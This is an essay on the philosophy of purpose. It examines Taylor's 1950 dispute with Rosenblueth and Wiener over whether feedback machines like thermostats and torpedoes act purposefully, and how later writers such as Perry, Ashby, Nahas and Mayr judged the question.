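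Taylor had to count tacit beliefs, because otherwise most of what people do all day would have no purpose. But if the man never thought about the chair, his belief that it would hold him seems to consist only in putting his full weight on it without testing it. A thermostat likewise turns on the heater without checking that it will warm the room. If a tacit belief is just a readiness to act as though something were so, then the thermostat believes that heaters give heat, and Taylor's account fails to rule out the machines he meant to exclude.

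Unlike a thermostat, though, a man can give up a tacit belief when it proves false. Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 degrees, the room is at 18, and a prankster has connected the thermostat to a cooling unit instead of the heater. The thermostat switches the unit on and keeps it running as the room falls to 16 degrees and then 14, because its circuit responds only to a room that is too cold. A man who had turned the same switch to get warm would soon turn it off and check what it was connected to. Similarly, after his chair collapses, he tests the next one with his hand before he sits down.

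So Taylor can exclude the thermostat by requiring that a belief, even a tacit one, respond to evidence. The target-seeking torpedo also fails this test, because if someone reverses its rudder cable, it will keep turning the wrong way until it runs out of fuel. The test relies on a difference in behavior, so Rosenblueth and Wiener would have to accept that the difference exists. They could say that it separates more intelligent purposes from less intelligent ones, while Taylor would say that it separates purpose from self-adjustment.

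### What Perry had already seen

The thesis Taylor found in Perry's 1917 paper closely resembles that of Rosenblueth and Wiener, down to the examples. Perry describes what he calls complementary adjustment, in which a system's response combines with a disturbance to give a constant result. He thinks the steam engine governor and the thermostat are genuine cases. He adds that human design is not essential to how such devices work, a point Rosenblueth and Wiener made again in 1950.

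His account is better than theirs in one respect. It counts an organism's response as complementary adjustment only if the disturbance releases energy the organism already holds in reserve, so that the size of the response has no fixed relation to the size of the stimulus. This is close to the distinction between a signal and a push, which the 1943 essay relies on but never explains. The requirement also excludes a candle flame that returns to its shape after a gust of wind, because the flame does nothing to offset the gust, and the original causes operate as before when the wind drops. The marble flicked up the side of a bowl is excluded for the same reason.

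Perry did not endorse the thesis, however. He granted that it wouldn't be nonsense to speak of such devices in terms of purpose, since "The important thing is to distinguish principles, and not to label them." But he wanted to reserve the word for something narrower, and his reason is more precise than anything in the exchange of 1950. He writes complementary adjustment as

*E* + *R* = *C*

where *E* is the effect of the environment, *R* the response, and *C* the constant result. If an open window lowers the temperature by 3 degrees, the heater has to raise it by 3, and the sum is zero. The response depends on the disturbance. The constant result is a law that describes what happens, and the heater doesn't come on *because* its coming on will have that result. For an act to occur for the sake of its result, Perry argues, the result would have to be what varies independently, so that the act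 occurs when it leads to that result and otherwise doesn't.

The thermostat connected to the cooling unit tests this directly, since it still responds even though its response no longer has the usual result. Perry says that purposive terms can be reserved for adjustment that is "plastic or modifiable", as when an animal changes how it acts because the old way has stopped working.

Some machines can do that too. Rózsahegyi describes the work of W. R. Ashby, whose *Design for a Brain* appeared in 1952. In Ashby's example, a cat that has never met a fire may go up to the flames and sniff at them until a coal burns it and pushes conditions inside its body past the limits they must stay within. The cat then keeps changing its behavior until those conditions are back within their limits. Ashby explained this by a second feedback loop, which changes how a system responds whenever its present responses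 fail, and he held that a machine could work the same way. Such a machine, connected to the cooling unit, would try other responses until one of them warmed the room, so its behavior would depend on results, much as Perry required.

It still wouldn't have what Taylor meant by a belief about the future. In Ashby's account, as Rózsahegyi reports it, the animal doesn't foresee the outcome of what it does, so it learns from the environment only by acting. A driver, by contrast, can reject a route that leads into a wall without first hitting the wall. He can also compare two roads he has never taken and choose the one he expects to be quicker.

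A machine could store a map and calculate the length of both roads before it moves. If it met a roadblock, it could correct the map and calculate again. Taylor could deny that the map is a belief, but in his chair example he already accepted that people can believe something without thinking about it, and Ducasse didn't object to describing beliefs as mechanisms. Perhaps Taylor could insist that the machine doesn't want to arrive. He would then have to say what wanting is, and his remark about tacit beliefs applies to desires as well. So the broad sense of belief need not include thermostats and torpedoes, but it gives Taylor little ground for excluding every machine.

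### Evidence for beliefs and desires

Rosenblueth and Wiener could still ask how Taylor finds out what anyone believes or wants. He made an exception for an agent's knowledge of his own purposes, but he has to judge other people's purposes by what they do and say, and speaking is a kind of behavior. Ducasse thought behaviorists and their opponents usually agree on whether a particular belief or desire is present, but disagree about how to describe it.

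Taylor's complaint that nothing in a machine's movements shows which result is its goal also applies to people. A single human act fits almost any desire if we may choose the belief to go with it. A man who wades into a river may want to drown, or he may want to reach the other side and believe that the water is shallow. As with the torpedo, we need more evidence to tell which, and we might learn that he had just asked a farmer where to cross.

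The equation for the car's steering leaves out some of this evidence. Suppose a driver is following the man to warn him that the bridge ahead has collapsed. Until the last few meters, the driver's car takes the same path as a murderer's would. Then a friend calls to say that the bridge is sound after all. The driver turns back, though nothing on the road has changed, whereas a murderer who got the same call would keep following the man.

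This gives Rosenblueth and Wiener's question a better answer than the one they expected. To analyze the car with a human driver, one has to consider what people tell the driver, and its effect depends on what he wants and what else he believes. For the mechanical controls in their example, the position of the man the car is following is enough.

Rosenblueth and Wiener could reply that a telephone call is an input and a turn of the wheel is an output, so their method can deal with both. That is correct, and controls could also be built to respond to messages. But their definition doesn't distinguish the driver who wants to save the man from the one who wants to kill him, because feedback from the man's position accounts for the steering of both. To predict what either driver will do after the next call, an observer has to attribute beliefs and desires to that driver, even if all the evidence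 for them comes from behavior.

### Taylor's later view

In another note to the rejoinder, Taylor referred readers to a paper by the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite on the problem of explaining events in such terms. Taylor later addressed the problem himself in *Action and Purpose* (1966), where he denied that purposive explanation reduces to causal explanation. Ducasse, by contrast, held that an explanation by purpose is a causal explanation in which the causes are a belief and a desire.

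One might deny that acting for a purpose is a kind of causation, because the right belief and desire can cause a movement without making it purposeful. Suppose the driver again wants his rival dead and believes that he has only to press the accelerator, but this time there is no wasp. The thought of what he could do horrifies him so much that his leg jerks, and the car shoots forward. His desire and his belief have jointly caused the movement, as Ducasse's definition requires, but he didn't run the man down on purpose.

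The philosopher Ruth Macklin criticized Taylor's claim, and it does face a serious difficulty. Suppose the driver is also late for work. He wants to arrive on time and he wants his rival dead, and he believes that driving fast down this road will serve both ends. He may still have sped up only because he was late. We would naturally say that the wish to be on time moved him and the other wish did not. Anyone who denies that purposive explanations are causal has to find another way to say what connects the act with one desire and not the other.

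The example of the driver whose leg jerks does not prove that causation is irrelevant either. A photograph shows a face only if the face helped to cause it, but a face can also mark the film by falling against the camera. The cause therefore has to work in the right way, and the same may be true of acts.

Feedback, which the cyberneticians had described, may be part of the right way for a belief and a desire to cause an action. A driver who runs a man down on purpose keeps adjusting as he goes. If the man dodges, the driver steers after him, and once he has hit him, he lifts his foot. The driver whose leg jerked makes no such corrections, so adding feedback to the belief and the desire would distinguish the two drivers. It would not help with a man who fires a gun, because nothing he sees after pulling the trigger can change the shot.

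## Which side did later philosophers think had the better of it?

There is no documented consensus about who won the 1950 exchange. Many later writers discussed feedback and purpose, but few compared Taylor's objections with the reply and judged between them. Rózsahegyi did so in 1969 and found something right on both sides. Nahas did so more briefly in 2025, siding with Taylor but holding that other critics had made deeper objections. For most other writers, we have only their views on feedback as an account of purpose. Those views don't show who they thought argued better, since someone might like the account and still think that Rosenblueth and Wiener defended it badly.

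People kept writing on the subject for more than thirty years, but writing on it did not amount to taking a side. A. C. Moulyn published *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* in *Philosophy of Science* in 1951, using the same title that Rosenblueth and Wiener had given their reply a few months before. In 1973, Richmond Campbell and Alexander Rosenberg extended the subject to computers in the same journal, in *Action, Purpose, and Consciousness Among the Computers*. Taylor's belief-desire account had left open whether a computer could have a purpose. Roger Faber wrote about goals and feedback in 1984.

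### The first critics and the enthusiasts

Nahas names C. West Churchman, Russell Ackoff, the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy and the philosopher J. O. Wisdom among the other critics of the cybernetic account in 1950 and 1951. According to him, Taylor and von Bertalanffy both objected that if the goal is something in the surroundings, a purposeful thing merely reacts to it, whereas we think of an animal as going after what it wants.

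A hungry fox, for instance, leaves its den before it has smelled anything. This is a difficulty for the claim by Rosenblueth and colleagues that signals from the goal direct the behavior. But a machine could also search this way, since an engineer could build a torpedo that circles until it picks up the sound of a ship.

Nahas also credits Taylor with the point that a torpedo's aim is the destruction of the ship, not the ship itself. If the fuse is a dud, the torpedo can steer perfectly and strike the hull, yet leave the ship afloat. The feedback loop would register no failure, because it measures direction and not damage. Rosenblueth and Wiener could answer that contact was the torpedo's own goal and that sinking ships was the navy's. This would fit the rest of their position, but it puts what most people would call the purpose of a torpedo outside the feedback that was supposed to explain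 it.

In Nahas's account of the objection, the adult form of an organism raises a similar difficulty because it doesn't exist while the organism is growing toward it. A tadpole, for example, can't receive signals from the frog it will become. Growth counts as behavior in the 1943 sense because it is a change that can be detected from outside, and it looks about as goal-directed as anything in nature. If something guides the tadpole's growth, it must be inside the tadpole, and biologists later proposed that genes play this role.

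The criticism did not reduce enthusiasm for cybernetics. In 1951 the anthropologist Gregory Bateson called the movement "the greatest single shift in human thinking since the days of Plato and Aristotle", partly because he thought it had finally resolved the problems of teleology. Bateson belonged to the group that met at the Macy conferences of 1946 to 1953, where cybernetics took shape.

Another member, the physiologist Ralph Gerard, was less comfortable. At the seventh conference he observed that the group had begun in an "as if" spirit, in which anyone could try out any idea, and had then started to talk as though the ideas were true. His remark applies to the dispute about purpose, though he wasn't defending Taylor. An engineer can make good predictions by treating a torpedo as if it had a purpose, but this doesn't show that it has one.

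### Rózsahegyi's divided verdict

Rózsahegyi thinks Taylor's account of purpose is obviously right about conscious human activity, but that he misused this truth by simply setting it against the cyberneticians' concept. In her view, he never asked what special meaning "purpose" might have in the study of self-regulating machines, and so he dismissed the problem along with a questionable solution to it.

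She puts much of the blame on Rosenblueth and Wiener, who had presented their principle as useful and necessary for interpreting certain behavior in both living and nonliving things. They had also named particular objects, such as a light or a rabbit, as goals. In her view, they went beyond a principle about machines without noticing. Readers could then reasonably think they were offering a test for purpose in general, as both Taylor and Scheffler did. She gives Rosenblueth and Wiener credit for trying to clarify their ideas rather than dismissing Taylor as a philosopher who had misread specialist work.

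She also credits the founders of cybernetics with seeing that feedback was an important common feature in the behavior of living and lifeless things. Engineers had used negative feedback long before cybernetics, and physiologists had already described circular relations between an organism and its environment. In her view, the founders' insight opened the way to automating tasks that people had thought only living matter could perform.

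The kind of defense she offers has a good precedent. Physicists say that a man holding a heavy box in place does no work on it, because the box does not move. The fact that his arms ache does not refute them, because "work" has a technical sense in physics. "Purpose" could have one in control engineering too.

But Rosenblueth and Wiener claimed to have one analysis for both people and machines, whereas physicists don't claim to have found out what a day's work is. If feedback defines purpose only in machines, Taylor could accept the definition without giving up his objection, so her verdict is closer to his than she suggests.

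### Nahas on where the idea came from

Taylor's remark that Perry had examined virtually the same thesis in 1917 has held up well. Nahas places the 1943 essay in a tradition he calls purposive behaviorism, whose members included Perry, Holt and the psychologist Edward Tolman. They agreed with other behaviorists that psychologists should study what organisms do and not rely on introspection. But they rejected the version associated with John B. Watson, which broke behavior down into small physical responses and which Tolman mocked as "muscle twitchism". They thought purpose shows up in what the whole animal does. An observer who looks only at the contractions in a rat's legs will miss that the rat is heading for the food.

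Nahas admits that his evidence for direct influence on the cyberneticians is limited and circumstantial. Wiener had taken Perry's and Holt's courses and corresponded with Perry. But in a 1942 letter to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, he complained that no behaviorist had ever really understood the possibilities of behavior. He may have been building on his teachers' work, or he may have thought he was starting afresh. The theories are similar either way, and Nahas notes that Taylor and other early readers saw the resemblance almost at once.

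The idea's age doesn't refute the feedback account, but it matters because, on Nahas's reading, the essay took over an old confusion along with the idea. Philosophers have long distinguished *extrinsic* purpose, which a thing gets from someone who makes or uses it, from *intrinsic* purpose, which belongs to a thing because of its own activity. A knife has the purpose of cutting because people want to cut with it. A growing plant seems directed toward its own survival whether or not anybody wants it to survive. Nahas thinks that neither the purposive behaviorists nor the cyberneticians explained this distinction, and that their comparison of organisms with machines made it harder to see.

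### Must a goal belong to an agent?

Nahas calls any theory that explains the purposes of organisms by modeling them on machines an "artifact model" of teleology. A knife's purpose is extrinsic, he argues, because it is borrowed from the people who made and used it. Not every purpose can be extrinsic, since each extrinsic purpose must come from something else that has purposes. A theory modeled on artifacts leaves out their makers and users, and so leaves out the source of the purposes it is meant to explain. Nahas concludes that the theory needs an agent, by which he means something that has goals intrinsically.

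He takes from Jonas the example of a helmsman under orders. The helmsman steers due east because the captain told him to, and the captain gave the order because the ship's owner wants the cargo in port. Feedback explains how the helmsman stays on course, but not why the course is due east. To explain that, we have to trace the orders back to someone who wants something on his own account.

This is a good argument that a machine can borrow a purpose only from something that already has one. It bears directly on Taylor's charge that we identify a machine's goal by tacitly bringing in human purposes. But it wouldn't persuade Rosenblueth and Wiener, who denied that a servomechanism's purpose is borrowed. A torpedo with crossed wires turns away from ships although nobody ordered it to. Nahas therefore needs to explain why turning away isn't the torpedo's own goal, and for this he draws on the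 French philosophers Georges Canguilhem and Gilbert Simondon.

Canguilhem, who had also trained in medicine, denied that illness is simply a departure from the average, because people feel ill before a doctor compares them with anyone else. They feel ill because something has gone wrong in their dealings with their surroundings. Nahas applies this to the patient with purpose tremor, who can learn to live with his condition, for example by holding his glass with both hands or by leaving it on the table and drinking through a straw. For Canguilhem, this ability to adopt new norms when the old ones fail belongs to living things, while a machine that overcorrects will continue to do so.

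The contrast is fair to the machines of 1943, but less fair to the kind Ashby described, which change their way of responding when it stops working and so might find their equivalent of the straw. Canguilhem would presumably have answered that Ashby's machine has no stake in whether it succeeds. But then his argument depends on having a stake, and flexibility is only a sign of having one.

Simondon also argues that an organism stays stable so that it can continue to grow and change. Ashby had compared the way an organism keeps its internal conditions within limits to the way a ship's dials must stay within a certain range. But while a thermostat only has to keep a room at 20 degrees, a bird keeps its eggs warm so that they will hatch. This example bears on whether feedback is sufficient for purpose, because it suggests that a loop which holds something constant captures only part of what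 an organism does.

Nahas acknowledges that this line of argument can show how organisms differ from machines without showing that we need purposes to explain what organisms do. Nahas infers this from the work of the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who in 1972 described living things as systems that continually produce their own parts and their own boundary. This seems to provide much of what the critics wanted, since such a system keeps itself alive and has something to lose. Yet they concluded that talk of purpose was dispensable, because it belonged to an observer's description and explained nothing about how the system works. Varela changed his mind shortly before his death, in a paper with Andreas Weber that drew on Jonas.

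Nahas himself proposes that an agent is a system that pursues a way of life, through many activities that fit together over its whole life cycle. An amoeba has a way of life, so it can have goals. On Taylor's account it would also need desires and beliefs, and it is hard to see what would count as an amoeba's belief. Nahas therefore agrees with Taylor that the torpedo has no purpose, but doesn't accept his account of purpose in terms of beliefs and desires.

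### The concept that neither side examined

A critic can also fault both parties. Wimsatt pointed out that people had applied "feedback" so widely that it had passed from technical into everyday speech, while philosophers and scientists debated the issues that cybernetics raised and neglected the concept of feedback itself. The neglect is serious for this dispute because nobody can test Taylor's claim that feedback is neither necessary nor sufficient for purpose unless they know which things have feedback.

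This is harder than it looks because the method of the 1943 essay ignores an object's internal structure. An early electronic use of feedback shows how that can lead to mistakes. In 1927 Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, was working on amplifiers for a transoceanic telephone system. The amplifiers would have to lie on the ocean floor for perhaps twenty years without maintenance while their vacuum tubes aged and weakened. According to *The Engineering of Purpose*, Black solved this by building amplifiers much stronger than necessary and using negative feedback to throw away most of the strength.

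In the simplest version,

overall amplification = *A* ÷ (1 + *A* × *B*)

where *A* is the amplification of the tubes alone and *B* is the fraction of the output that returns to oppose the input. If *A* is 10,000 and *B* is 0.1, the overall amplification is 10,000 ÷ 1,001, or about 9.99. If the tubes then lose half their strength, so that *A* is 5,000, the overall amplification is 5,000 ÷ 501, or about 9.98. The tubes are half as good and a caller would never know.

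Suppose this amplifier is sealed in one box, and a plain amplifier without feedback that also multiplies every signal by 9.99 is sealed in another. When both are new, they give the same output for any signal an observer sends in, so she can't tell which box contains the feedback loop. To find out, she has to disturb the inside of a box or wait for the tubes to weaken, which halves the output of the plain amplifier but not that of the other.

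She has no such trouble with a torpedo or a thermostat, because their loops run through the surroundings, where she can disturb them. The 1943 method therefore works for most of the examples in that paper, but it can't be relied on to detect feedback in general. This supports Taylor on whether an observer may ignore what a thing is made of. It helps him less in the rest of the argument, because he accepted the same intuitive concept of feedback as his opponents.

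### Did the debate lapse?

In *On Purposeful Systems* (1972), Fred Emery and Ackoff, one of the critics of 1950, attributed the lack of recent debate among philosophers to "scholarly collusion in agreeing not to raise embarrassing questions". Thomas Simon quotes the remark in *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness* (1976) and agrees that the role of words such as "goal" and "purpose" in science had recently received little widespread attention.

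Simon writes that most of those who had considered the question tried to show that scientists could do without words like "goal" and "purpose". He mentions Nagel, R. B. Braithwaite and Gerd Sommerhoff, who all offered analyses of goal-direction and purpose in other terms. To succeed, such an analysis must replace each sentence that mentions a goal with one that does not, without losing any of its content. For example, a reductionist might replace "The thermostat's goal is to keep the room at 20 degrees" with "The heater runs when the room is below 20 degrees and stops when it is not". If the second sentence covers everything in the first, the word "goal" was only shorthand.

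We can test the replacement sentence by loosening a wire so that the heater stays off. The sentence is then false, but the owner still thinks the thermostat is supposed to keep the room at 20 degrees, and calls a repairman for that reason. A reductionist can add that the heater *would* run if the wire were sound, but then has to explain, without mentioning what the thermostat is for, why a sound wire is the right condition to consider. This may be the sort of embarrassing question Ackoff and Emery had in mind.

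Simon's division between those who eliminate such words and those who keep them only roughly matches the two sides of 1950. Rosenblueth and his colleagues tried to define purpose by outputs and correlations, which puts them near the reductionists, but they left the phrase "directed to" in their definition. Taylor replaced purpose with belief and desire, and did not deny until 1966 that purposive explanation reduces to causal explanation. *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness* names two notable exceptions to the reductionist trend, Larry Wright and "C. Taylor". The second is Charles Taylor, so the reference doesn't support Richard. Simon's title suggests that he still thought the cybernetic approach worth pursuing a quarter of a century after the exchange.

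Nahas has a more mundane explanation for the silence. He finds that the cybernetic account of teleology never developed after its critics attacked it, and he suggests that the critics and the cyberneticians had little contact. Members of the group were more interested in applying their ideas than in examining the foundations, and they moved on to separate projects after the last Macy conference in 1953. He also thinks that by 1948 "information" had replaced "teleology" as their term for what machines and living things have in common, and it lacked the older word's two-thousand-year history of dispute.

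If so, we can't read the silence as a concession to Taylor, or as a sign that his opponents thought they had answered him. By 1968 philosophers thought of the essay as a classic, and Nahas estimates that it is now the most cited modern work on teleology. But critics cite it too, so its fame doesn't show that readers thought Rosenblueth and Wiener had won the argument. People often remember Taylor's criticism for the reply it provoked.

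### Those who built on feedback

The most favorable judgments of the feedback account come from writers who use it. Gary Cziko's *The Things We Do*, which contains *The Engineering of Purpose*, presents it as a breakthrough in the study of behavior, mainly because it replaces backward causation with present causes and effects arranged in a circle.

He also thinks it extended what physiologists already knew. Walter Cannon, with whom Rosenblueth had worked at Harvard, had shown how the involuntary nervous system keeps conditions inside the body steady, for example by making us sweat or shiver. Cannon had little interest in the voluntary system, which moves the limbs. Wiener in effect proposed that this system controls the organism's surroundings in much the same way. Walking over to a fire, for example, warms a person from the outside, as shivering does from the inside. On this view, an animal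 uses behavior to control what happens to it, whereas psychologists had usually thought that the environment controls behavior.

Cziko uses Rosenblueth and Wiener's question about the car that follows a man as the chapter's epigraph but doesn't mention Taylor's answer, so his praise isn't a verdict on the exchange. It still counts against the suggestion that the concept is useless, because a concept that groups shivering with walking to the fire has some use. He goes too far in calling Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow the first to establish a clear link between animate behavior and feedback devices, given what Perry had written about thermostats in 1917.

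*Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) likewise ties a scientifically usable notion of a goal to the negative feedback loop. Powers held a similar view, in which the goal is stored inside the organism. Neither position refutes Taylor's claim that a machine can regulate itself without having a purpose, since a critic can accept that feedback explains how goals work and still ask whose goals they are.

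Falk (1981), in *Purpose, Feedback, and Evolution*, comes closest to judging directly against Taylor. Falk defends the view that negative feedback explains what purposiveness is, and claims to refute one of Taylor's arguments. But that argument was meant to show that evolutionary theory can't revive teleology, and evolution was not a main issue in the 1950 exchange. Falk also cites two of Taylor's later books, so the argument may well come from something Taylor wrote after 1950.

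Falk's positive view is that evolution explains how naturally adapted feedback systems came to exist, although evolution is not itself a feedback system and has no purpose. If that is right, a frog's tendency to correct its aim at a fly needs no designer, and an observer can identify its goal without relying on anyone's intentions. Taylor's charge, however, was about lifeless things such as torpedoes, which did not evolve. Falk grants that such an account leaves people dissatisfied because it can't eliminate luck.

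Biologists went further in the same direction. Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word "teleonomy" in 1958, and in 1974 Ernst Mayr used it for processes that are goal-directed because a program controls them. In living things this was the genetic program, which would explain how a tadpole grows toward a form it has never encountered. Mayr declared the problem of teleology solved and gave cybernetics much of the credit. But Mayr, one of the cyberneticians' best-known admirers, agreed with Taylor about the torpedo, the example they had made famous. According to Nahas, he held that the naval officer, not the torpedo, determines the torpedo's target.

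Nahas doubts that Mayr could then end his explanation at the genes. A program in the ordinary sense is also something that someone writes for a purpose. And if the goal is whatever the program specifies, a mutation can't be an error. One mutation makes a fruit fly grow legs on its head in place of antennae, and by this standard the fly has developed correctly.
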